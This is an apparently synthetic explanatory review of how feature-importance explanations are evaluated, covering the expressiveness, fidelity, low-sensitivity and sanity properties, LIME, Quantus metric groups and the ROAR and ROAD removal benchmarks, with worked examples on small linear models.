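# Four properties asked of feature-importance explanations: expressiveness, fidelity, low sensitivity and sanity

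## Feature importance and the four properties asked of it

A feature-importance explanation is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one particular output of a machine-learning model. When a credit model turns down an application, the applicant's debts might get a high score and the length of employment a low one. When a classifier labels a film review negative, two words might get high scores and the rest scores near zero. Researchers also call the scores attributions or, for images, saliency maps.

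People use these scores as evidence about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. United States law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons, and one US bank has proposed choosing those reasons by feature score. If the scores misrepresent the model, the applicant gets the wrong reasons. Methods often disagree about the same prediction, so at least some scores must misrepresent the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

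There is usually no known correct answer to settle such disputes, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, add that the field has no accepted definition of a correct explanation. Researchers therefore state properties that a good explanation should have and test for them. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, listed four: expressiveness, fidelity, low sensitivity and sanity.

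### Scoring features and selecting them

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, ..., x_d) and returns a number. For a classifier, the number is usually the probability of one class. Each entry of x is a feature, such as a pixel of an image, a word of a text or a column of a table. The explanation is a list of d scores, one for each feature, and methods that compute a new list for each input are called instance-wise. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, write the explanation as a function of both the model and the input. This notation will be useful later because changing either one can change the scores.

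An explanation can also name a set of features without giving their scores. A mask records this selection with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to hide, although some methods use soft masks with values in between. The usual way to turn scores into a selection is the top-k rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring features for a k chosen by the user. This loses information. With k = 2, scores of (4, 2, 0.1, 0) become the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), which no longer shows that the first feature scored twice as high as the second. With k = 3, the third feature gets the same value as the first, although its score was only 0.1.

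Most models need a value for every feature, so hiding a feature means replacing its value with another. Liang and colleagues use zeros. Sarpong and Commey list other options, such as the average of the data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image. The choice can change the scores.

An explainer is the method or trained network that produces the scores or the mask. Some systems pair it with a second network, the approximator, which predicts the model's output from the kept features only. Most explainers belong to one of three kinds:

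- Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a well-known variant, accumulates those rates along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.
- Perturbation methods alter or remove features and record what happens to the output. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs at points scattered around the input, and SHAP divides the output among the features as game theory divides a payout among players.
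- Trained explainers are neural networks that learn over a whole dataset to produce scores or a mask for any new input in one pass. This makes them fast. On film reviews, Liang and colleagues measured about a ten-thousandth of a second per explanation for a trained explainer named L2X, against three hundredths of a second for LIME.

### The list of 2020

Liang and colleagues list the four properties in the introduction to a paper about their own trained explainer and cite earlier work for each.

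- Expressiveness: only a small number of features should have relatively high scores. The one reference is the 2016 paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME.
- Fidelity: the model's output should depend mainly on the high-scoring features. Here they cite eight works, among them the LIME paper again, the papers behind the trained explainers L2X, VIBI and CXPlain, the paper by Yeh and colleagues, and a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes features and retrains the model.
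- Low sensitivity: the scores should withstand adversarial attacks, meaning changes that someone has chosen in order to upset them. They cite Yeh and colleagues once more, along with papers by Dombrowski, Heo and Zhang and their respective co-authors.
- Sanity: the scores should depend on the model. The reference is a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues on sanity checks for saliency maps.

The list summarises a literature and gives no formal definitions. It does not specify how many features count as few, how much of the output may depend on low-scoring features, or how large an attack the scores must withstand. Anyone testing a property has to make these choices, and two tests of the same property can rest on different ones. Shanklin and colleagues show this for fidelity by proving that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

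The term "adversarial attacks" is also used loosely. It covers tampering with the model, as in the paper by Heo, Joo and Moon, as well as the small changes to an image that most readers will think of.

### One small model, four checks

A linear model with four features, f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0x₄, outputs 6.1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the gradient method gives the scores (4, 2, 0.1, 0).

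Expressiveness holds, since two features carry 6 of the total of 6.1.

For fidelity, keep those two features and set the others to zero: the output is 6, nearly what it was. Then do the reverse and set the two high scorers to zero, which leaves 0.1. The output does depend mainly on them. (A selection of all four features would pass both checks trivially, which is one reason to ask for expressiveness too.)

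Testing low sensitivity requires a second input close to the first, such as (1.1, 0.9, 1, 1). The output changes to 6.3, but the gradient stays at (4, 2, 0.1, 0) because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient can differ a good deal between neighbouring inputs. Sensitivity also depends on the explanation method. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input would give (4.4, 1.8, 0.1, 0) at the second input, a small shift.

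Testing sanity requires a second model. Swapping the weights of x₁ and x₄ gives g(x) = 0x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 4x₄. At (1, 1, 1, 1) this model also returns 6.1, so the swap can't be detected from the input and output. The scores must therefore change to (0, 2, 0.1, 4), and the gradient's scores do.

An explainer that returns (1, 1, 1, 1) for every input and every model satisfies low sensitivity perfectly, because no attack can change its scores. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that a "vacuous constant explanation" is optimal if one measures only sensitivity. This explainer fails sanity, because it gives f and g identical scores. It is also not expressive, and it gives the useless x₄ the same score as x₁.

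Changing the constant to (1, 1, 0, 0) fixes the last two faults. For f at this input, the explainer now names two features. Keeping them leaves 6, removing them leaves 0.1, and the scores still never change. Three of the four properties therefore hold, even though the explainer had no access to the model. The problem appears only when g replaces f, because keeping x₁ and x₂ then leaves 2 out of 6.1.

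Sanity alone is a weak requirement, though. Suppose an explainer assigns the gradient's scores in reverse order, so that the least important feature gets the highest score. For f it returns (0, 0.1, 2, 4). These scores change when the weights change, concentrate on two features and stay the same under small changes of the input, yet the two features with the highest scores account for only 0.1 of the total of 6.1. Of the four properties, this explainer fails only fidelity.

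The two counterexamples fail at different points because the properties involve different comparisons. Expressiveness and fidelity concern the scores for one model at one input, low sensitivity concerns how the scores differ between two inputs, and sanity concerns how they differ between two models.

### Words with other meanings elsewhere

*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of such properties, reports that papers use the same term for different quantities and also call the same quantity by different names. So every name in the 2020 list, except perhaps sanity, needs some care.

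"Sensitivity" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It is also the name of an axiom. As Sarpong and Commey state it, the axiom requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction. So one author may praise a method for satisfying sensitivity and another for having low sensitivity, and they mean different things. In the example, the axiom requires a nonzero score for x₃, even though its weight is only 0.1. The gradient satisfies this requirement, but the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) gives x₃ a score of zero. The word also appears in four of the six groups of measures on the Quantus toolkit's current package page, PyPI's *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*. Many authors prefer "robustness" or "stability" for the property in the 2020 list.

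Liang and colleagues use "expressiveness" for a property also called sparsity, compactness or low complexity. Elsewhere the word often means the richness of the language in which a method can explain, such as if-then rules, decision trees, weighted sums or ordinary sentences. In that sense, a list of feature scores is equally expressive whether two or two hundred of them are high.

Many researchers call fidelity "faithfulness". Shanklin and colleagues note that some also call it "completeness", which can cause confusion because completeness is also the name of an axiom. The axiom requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. The scores in the example satisfy it, since 4 + 2 + 0.1 + 0 = 6.1 and the output drops from 6.1 to 0 when all features are set to zero.

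The terms "local" and "global" can mislead because they have two meanings. In most of the field, a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the whole model. Liang and colleagues, like Yeh and colleagues, instead call a method local if it gives rates of change and global if it gives amounts of change. For example, at x₁ = 2 the model f has a rate of 4 for that feature and an amount of 8. Both numbers explain a single prediction, so both are local in the usual sense.

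### The four properties and current toolkits

Quantus is an open-source Python library of measures of explanation quality. Hedström and colleagues sort these measures into six groups. Other work has adopted the groups, including *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanation methods for models that combine data types such as text and images. Four of the groups correspond to the four properties. The last column gives the number of entries on the current package page.

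| Group in Quantus | What the measures test | Property in the 2020 list | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with higher scores affect the output more | Fidelity | 12 |
| Robustness | Whether the scores hold steady under slight changes of the input | Low sensitivity | 8 |
| Complexity | Whether few features carry the explanation | Expressiveness | 3 |
| Randomisation | Whether the scores deteriorate as the model's parameters or the data labels become random | Sanity | 4 |
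| Localisation | Whether high scores fall inside a region marked beforehand, such as a box around an object | None | 7 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the scores obey stated rules, such as completeness | None | 3 |

The match is approximate in places. Robustness in Quantus requires that the model's output stay about the same, a condition the 2020 list lacks. The condition matters because if a change to the input alters the output, the explanation should change too. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate property, contrastivity.

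Complexity measures often use only the scores. One is the entropy of the features' shares of the total score, which is low when a few features dominate. As expected, the scores (4, 2, 0.1, 0) have a lower entropy, 0.71, than the constant scores (1, 1, 1, 1), at 1.39. But the reversed scores (0, 0.1, 2, 4) also have an entropy of 0.71, because entropy does not depend on which features have the highest scores. The package page warns that a measure may not capture what its inventor claims, and gives the use of entropy for complexity as its example.

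The 2020 list has no counterpart for two groups, localisation and the axioms. Omitting localisation is easier to defend, because a model may recognise an animal by the grass behind it, and a correct explanation would then put high scores outside the box around the animal. Omitting the axioms is more serious, because a rule such as completeness fixes the size of the scores, while the 2020 list is worded mostly in terms of which features rank high.

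The list also leaves out the reader. The 2026 paper on contrastive learning distinguishes an explanation's content from its presentation and from its context or task, and all four properties concern content. The list doesn't cover privacy either, so an explanation could have all four properties and still reveal something the person wanted to keep private. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained an attack model to infer attributes such as sex and race from feature scores, without the predictions. The best defence they tried cut the risk of the attack by about half.

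One score per feature also cannot express how features act together. For example, h(x) = x₁x₂ equals 1 at the input (1, 1), and setting either feature or both to zero reduces it to 0. No pair of scores correctly predicts all three drops. Scores of (1, 1) are right for each single removal but add up to a drop of 2 when both features are removed, while scores of (0.5, 0.5) are right for the joint removal but predict a drop of only 0.5 for each single one.

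## LIME: why an explanation should name few features

Giving each feature a single score already simplifies the model, and LIME simplifies it further by leaving most of the features out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin explain why in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the only work Liang and colleagues cite for expressiveness. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably work out why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. In the paper's example of a usable explanation, sneezing and headache count for a flu diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare these three entries with what she already knows.

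### How LIME builds a short list

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier. It first describes the input in units that a person can recognise, whatever the model itself uses. For text these are words. For images they are super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then takes five steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of words deleted or super-pixels greyed out.
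2. Run the model on each copy z and record the output f(z).
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w·z′ to the outputs, where z′ has a 1 for each unit kept and a 0 for each unit removed.
5. Allow at most K of the weights in w to differ from zero. These weights are the explanation.

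Formally, the explanation is the g that minimises L + Ω(g). L is the weighted error of the fit, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², summed over the copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's experiments, Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise.

Without Ω, LIME would minimise L alone and usually give some weight to almost every word in the document, because an extra word can only lower the fitting error or leave it unchanged. Ω limits the explanation to K words, however much another word would improve the fit. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the Lasso, a regression method that sets small weights to exactly zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen words by least squares.

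The choice of units matters as much as their number, K. Ten super-pixels can cover thousands of pixels, so an image explanation is short only if one counts patches rather than pixels. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the chosen units. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, and a list of patches can't explain that behaviour.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME finds the right features on models trained to use at most ten words for any one product review. With K set to 10, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Because K was chosen to match the models' limit, the test doesn't cover a model that uses more features than K.

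### Three experiments with people

In the first experiment, people had to choose between two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. On held-out posts, the original classifier was right 94.0% of the time and a cleaned-up version 88.6%. But on web pages about the same subjects, the cleaned-up version did better, with 69.0% right against 57.3% for the original. The original had learned coincidental patterns in its training data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class.

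Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw explanations of at most six words for each of six posts, then picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were four conditions, with 100 workers in each. Workers did well in all four, including those that used a simple word-removal procedure instead of LIME. They did best with LIME explanations of posts chosen to cover many important words without repetition.

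In the second experiment, ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words for each post, and marked the words that the worse classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker and showed each new version to five more people. Another round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew no machine learning. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

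The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations.

| Students' answers | Before the explanations | After |
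|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The classifier also suited LIME unusually well, because it depended on one thing, which a very short explanation could fully describe. More importantly for expressiveness, none of the three experiments compared different values of K, so they show that people can use short explanations, but not that longer ones would have been less useful.

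### Measuring how few features carry the scores

The simplest measure is the number of features i with |φᵢ| > τ, where φᵢ is the score of feature i and τ is a threshold. LIME's limit K applies to this count with τ = 0. The count can depend heavily on τ. For the scores (4, 2, 0.1, 0) from the earlier example, it is three when τ = 0.05 and two when τ = 1.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) avoids the threshold by using the entropy of the features' shares. Quantus also includes this measure. With shares pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which ranges from 0, when one feature has the whole score, to ln d, when all d features have equal scores. Its exponential can serve as an effective number of features, about 2 for (4, 2, 0.1, 0).

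Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, which economists apply to unequal incomes, and find with it that adversarially trained models tend to have sparser explanations. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) adopts the same measure. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest, a₁, to largest, a_d, and A as their sum, the index is

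G = 1 − 2 Σ (aₖ/A) · (d − k + 0.5)/d, summed over k from 1 to d.

For (4, 2, 0.1, 0), the sorted scores are 0, 0.1, 2 and 4, and their multipliers are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 0 + 0.0625 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.3125. Dividing by the sum of the scores, 6.1, gives 0.215, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.215 = 0.57. Four equal scores give G = 0. G reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/d when only one feature has a non-zero score, which is slightly below the 1.0 that Chalasani and colleagues state.

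The three measures can disagree, as two longer lists show:

| Scores | Features above a tenth of the top score | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0.1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Four equal scores | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 100 equal scores | 100 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Ten equal scores and 90 zeros | 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The last list is sparser than the first by the Gini index but more complex by entropy. The results differ because the Gini index measures concentration relative to the number of features, so adding irrelevant features with zero scores raises it but leaves the entropy unchanged. If the concern is how much a person has to read, the count or the entropy is more relevant.

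Combining explanations can also easily make them less sparse. Bhatt and colleagues describe two methods that return the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each explanation gives weight to only one feature and has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features.

### Whether shorter explanations help people

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length of explanations, using 2, 5 or 10 lines. The explanations were sets of if-then rules, not feature scores. To keep participants from relying on prior knowledge, the researchers wrote rules about the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suited them. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a changed input would alter the answer. After the researchers excluded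 people who failed the practice questions, 59 remained in the food version of the length experiment and 69 in the medical version.

Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and people rated longer rule sets as harder to use. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. An earlier study with a similar design, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the same pattern. Since Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, any difficulty may have led to slower answers rather than wrong ones. Each new concept added about six seconds, so an explanation's difficulty depends on more than the number of items in it.

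A larger set of experiments tested whether people make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, its weights were either visible or hidden, and its predictions were the same in every condition. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

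Visible weights even made people less likely to correct the model when it was badly wrong. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, this happened with the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms and which the model priced far too high. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the effect essentially disappeared, which suggests that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment itself. In an unplanned analysis, participants who saw eight weights did worst on several measures. This fits the argument for naming few features, but it's weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

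Other evidence favors longer explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and co-authors in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked.

In both experiments on length, participants compared short and long explanations that were all correct. The two-feature model used only two features, and the two-line rule sets were complete. When LIME cuts the list at K for a model that uses many features, it saves the same reading time but also removes true information. Neither experiment measured the effect of that loss.

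### A model with a hundred equal features

That drawback is easiest to see in a model that adds up 100 features, each equal to 1, and outputs 100. The correct explanation gives every feature a score of 1. These scores satisfy completeness, but they have the highest possible entropy and a Gini index of 0. Bhatt and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that an explanation with equal scores is complex "even if it is faithful".

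Suppose an explainer lists ten of the features and assigns zero importance to the rest. The Gini index rises to 0.90, but keeping only those ten features gives an output of 10, and removing them leaves 90. The list therefore fails sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two usual checks of fidelity. It also wrongly suggests that the ten differ from the other 90. Every other list of ten has the same fault, so no explanation can be both short and faithful in this example.

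LIME's fit can make the description worse. The linear model in the paper has no constant term, so with K = 10 the ten weights must add up to the whole output near the input, which is about 100. Each feature therefore gets a weight close to 10, but removing any one of them would lower the output by only 1.

How often real models resemble this one is an empirical question. The snow detector is at the other extreme, while a classifier that relies on faint evidence from most of a long document may be closer to the sum. If a method always returns K features, the user can't tell these two kinds of model apart. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user that figure.

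### Choosing the length

A fixed K is easy to implement and makes explanations equally long for every input, but that length is often wrong. For the four-feature model with scores (4, 2, 0.1, 0), K = 3 adds a feature that accounts for less than 2% of the output. For the sum of 100 features, K = 10 leaves out 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that K could differ between inputs, but used a constant and left varying it to later work.

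One way to adapt K is to keep adding features until they preserve a set share of the output. With a threshold of 90%, the four-feature model needs two features, which give 6 out of 6.1, and the sum needs 90. A list of 90 features is too long to be of much use to a reader, but its length shows that the prediction has no short explanation. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a method of this kind by Shitole and co-authors, which searches for a small part of an image that keeps at least 90% of the model's confidence on the whole image. They object that this method works only when the model was confident to begin with, and that a search guided by confidence alone is often unstable.

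A length penalty counts a fixed amount against an explanation for each feature it lists, and some trained explainers include one in their training. If the penalty is 0.5 units of output per feature, a feature stays on the list when removing it would lose more than 0.5 units. The list then has two features for the four-feature model and all 100 for the sum. At a penalty of 1.5, the list still has two features for the four-feature model but none for the sum, because each of the sum's features is worth only 1. So a penalty adapts the list to the input, but a small change in the penalty can change the list completely, and the right penalty depends on the scale of the model's output.

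Chen and colleagues' method, LIMA, does not fix the length of an explanation in advance. It divides an image into regions and ranks them by how much each adds to the regions already chosen. The user can stop at any point in the ranking, so one run provides a list of three regions as well as a list of ten. A region that repeats evidence already on the list adds little, so it ranks low. The search score combines the model's confidence with three other criteria, so the top regions are not necessarily the smallest set that preserves the output. In their tests on eight models, LIMA improved on earlier methods by an average of 36.3% on a measure of how quickly the model's response returns as regions are added in order. For the sum of 100 equal features, however, every ranking is equally good, and the first ten features still account for only a tenth of the output.

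## ROAR: testing fidelity by removing features

The simplest test of fidelity is to remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. This works for the linear models above because setting a feature to zero removes only its contribution. But removing pixels from a photograph means painting over them, and a photograph with half its pixels painted grey is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The output may fall because the classifier handles such inputs poorly, even if the painted pixels had little to do with the original prediction.

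Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the remaining pixels, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on damaged photographs. By the simple removal test, a random choice of pixels would have looked like an excellent explanation.

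### Remove, retrain, measure

Hooker and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on damaged images, in a benchmark they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method first scores every pixel of every training and test image. The researchers then replace the highest-scoring fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour, train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding the pixels that carry information about the class.

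They did this on ImageNet, on Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (photographs of birds), removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels. At each setting they trained five classifiers and averaged the results. Two controls ignored the classifier altogether. One ranked pixels at random, and the other was a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image. This table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after removal of 90% of the pixels:

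| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

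The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every removal level, but in their full list of accuracies, Guided Backprop slightly beat the random ranking on all three datasets when they removed only 10% of the pixels.

The last two methods in the table score 15 copies of an image, each with different random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the 15 scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did very badly. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked most important lowered accuracy by less than two points.

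The basic methods do poorly partly because they give some pixels negative scores. ROAR ranks a pixel with a large negative score last, even though it may have affected the prediction strongly. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, without any averaging, the basic methods did slightly better than random. The "worse than random" result therefore applies to rankings by signed score, and a user who looks at the size of the scores gets a somewhat better explanation than the table suggests.

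### Whether the retrained model can stand in for the original

ROAR has a weakness as a test of fidelity, because it measures the accuracy of a different classifier from the one that the method explained. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely informed the original classifier too. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were of no use to the classifier or other pixels carry the same information. With redundant pixels, accuracy should fall only once all the copies are removed, which is one reason to test several removal levels.

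Another check of the benchmark used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. It used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until removal reached the informative features.

This check is less conclusive than it looks. All 16 features in the artificial data share a noise term, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. Removing the uninformative features hurts such a model because it depended on them. The retrained model still performs well because it can learn to cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly finds which features carry information about the label, but fidelity concerns which features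 the original model used.

ROAR can score a random ranking higher than a correct explanation. Suppose the input contains two identical copies of the answer, A and D, and the model uses only A. A correct explanation ranks A first. If ROAR removes A from every input, the retrained model uses D and accuracy stays at 100%. If a random ranking instead removes each copy independently with a probability of one half, both copies are missing from a quarter of the inputs. With two equally common labels, the retrained model is right half the time on those inputs, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. ROAR scores the random ranking higher because removing its features lowers accuracy more.

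Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that ignore some features, such as a decision stump, and recommend recomputing the scores after each retraining. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks because every feature can contribute to the output. ROAR may be less reliable for these networks than they suggest, because a deep network can also learn to give a redundant feature almost no weight.

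### Masks that reveal the class

Another objection is that the shape of the painted area can reveal the label. Suppose a classifier must predict whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR paints over the left side in some images and the right side in others. The object is gone, but the retrained classifier can predict the label from which side is grey. Accuracy stays at 100%, so ROAR gives a correct explanation the worst possible result.

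The example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They analyse the problem with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after painting. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

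ROAR in effect measures the left-hand side. Only the first term on the right concerns the remaining pixel values. The second is the class information in the mask itself, and the third subtracts any of that information that can't be recovered from the painted image. In the left-or-right example, the first term is zero, the second is one bit, which is enough to determine the side, and the third is zero because the mask is visible in the painted image.

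To find out how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. The retrained classifier on Food 101 may also have recognised dishes partly by the shape of the painted area, which suggests another explanation for plain SmoothGrad's poor result there.

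To make the removed pixels harder to detect, they replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving weight 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones, and then add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve for all the missing values together. They trained a network to spot the replaced pixels, and it did much worse with this method than with a fixed colour.

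They then compared how different versions of the test rank eight explanation methods. One version removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a method scores better if accuracy falls quickly. The reverse version removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, and a method scores better if accuracy falls slowly. The table gives the rank correlations between versions, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

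| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last of four related methods in one removal order and first in the other. With the new filling it came first in both, ahead of the squared and variance versions that had done so well in ROAR. This contradicts Hooker and colleagues' ranking for Integrated Gradients, although Rong and colleagues worked mainly with much smaller images.

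The last two rows of the table are also relevant to the first objection. If retraining hardly changes the ranking, a researcher can skip it and test the model that the method explained. Rong and colleagues call this version ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took them 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

With ROAD, the two removal orders still disagree considerably, with a correlation of about 0.6. Its filling method also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it doesn't carry over to words or table columns. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the results of both ROAR and ROAD. EVAL-X, another response to leaking masks, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs to evaluate selections.

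### Measures that use the original model

Most other measures of fidelity leave the model unchanged and examine a single input. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for the input being explained, φ is the list of scores, and R is the set of selected features, usually the top k.

| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over perturbations I | Low |
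| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(only R kept) | Low |
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(R removed) | High |
| Insertion | Average over k of f(only top k kept) | High |
| Deletion | Average over k of f(top k removed) | Low |

Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity, which compares the change in output predicted from the feature scores with the actual change. The perturbation I is the amount subtracted from each feature. The predicted change, I·φ, is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its feature's score.

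The insertion and deletion averages in the table correspond to the areas under two curves. To draw the insertion curve, one starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the features in order of their scores and plots the output after each step. For the deletion curve, one starts from the full input and removes the features in the same order.

The linear model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0x₄ is an easy case for seeing how the measures behave. The input is again (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to zero. R contains the top two features, and infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time.

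| Scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (4, 2, 0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.55 | 0.55 |
| Reversed: (0, 0.1, 2, 4) | 9.81 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.03 |
| Doubled: (8, 4, 0.2, 0) | 5.00 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.55 | 0.55 |

All five measures rate the correct scores above the reversed ones. Only infidelity detects the doubling, because the other four use only the order of the features, not the size of their scores.

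Infidelity depends heavily on the choice of perturbations, so a researcher who chooses them can largely determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for some choice. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with a baseline, the best explanations are those that satisfy the completeness axiom. If the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation approaches the gradient. A particular weighting of all possible subsets of features leads to the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based.

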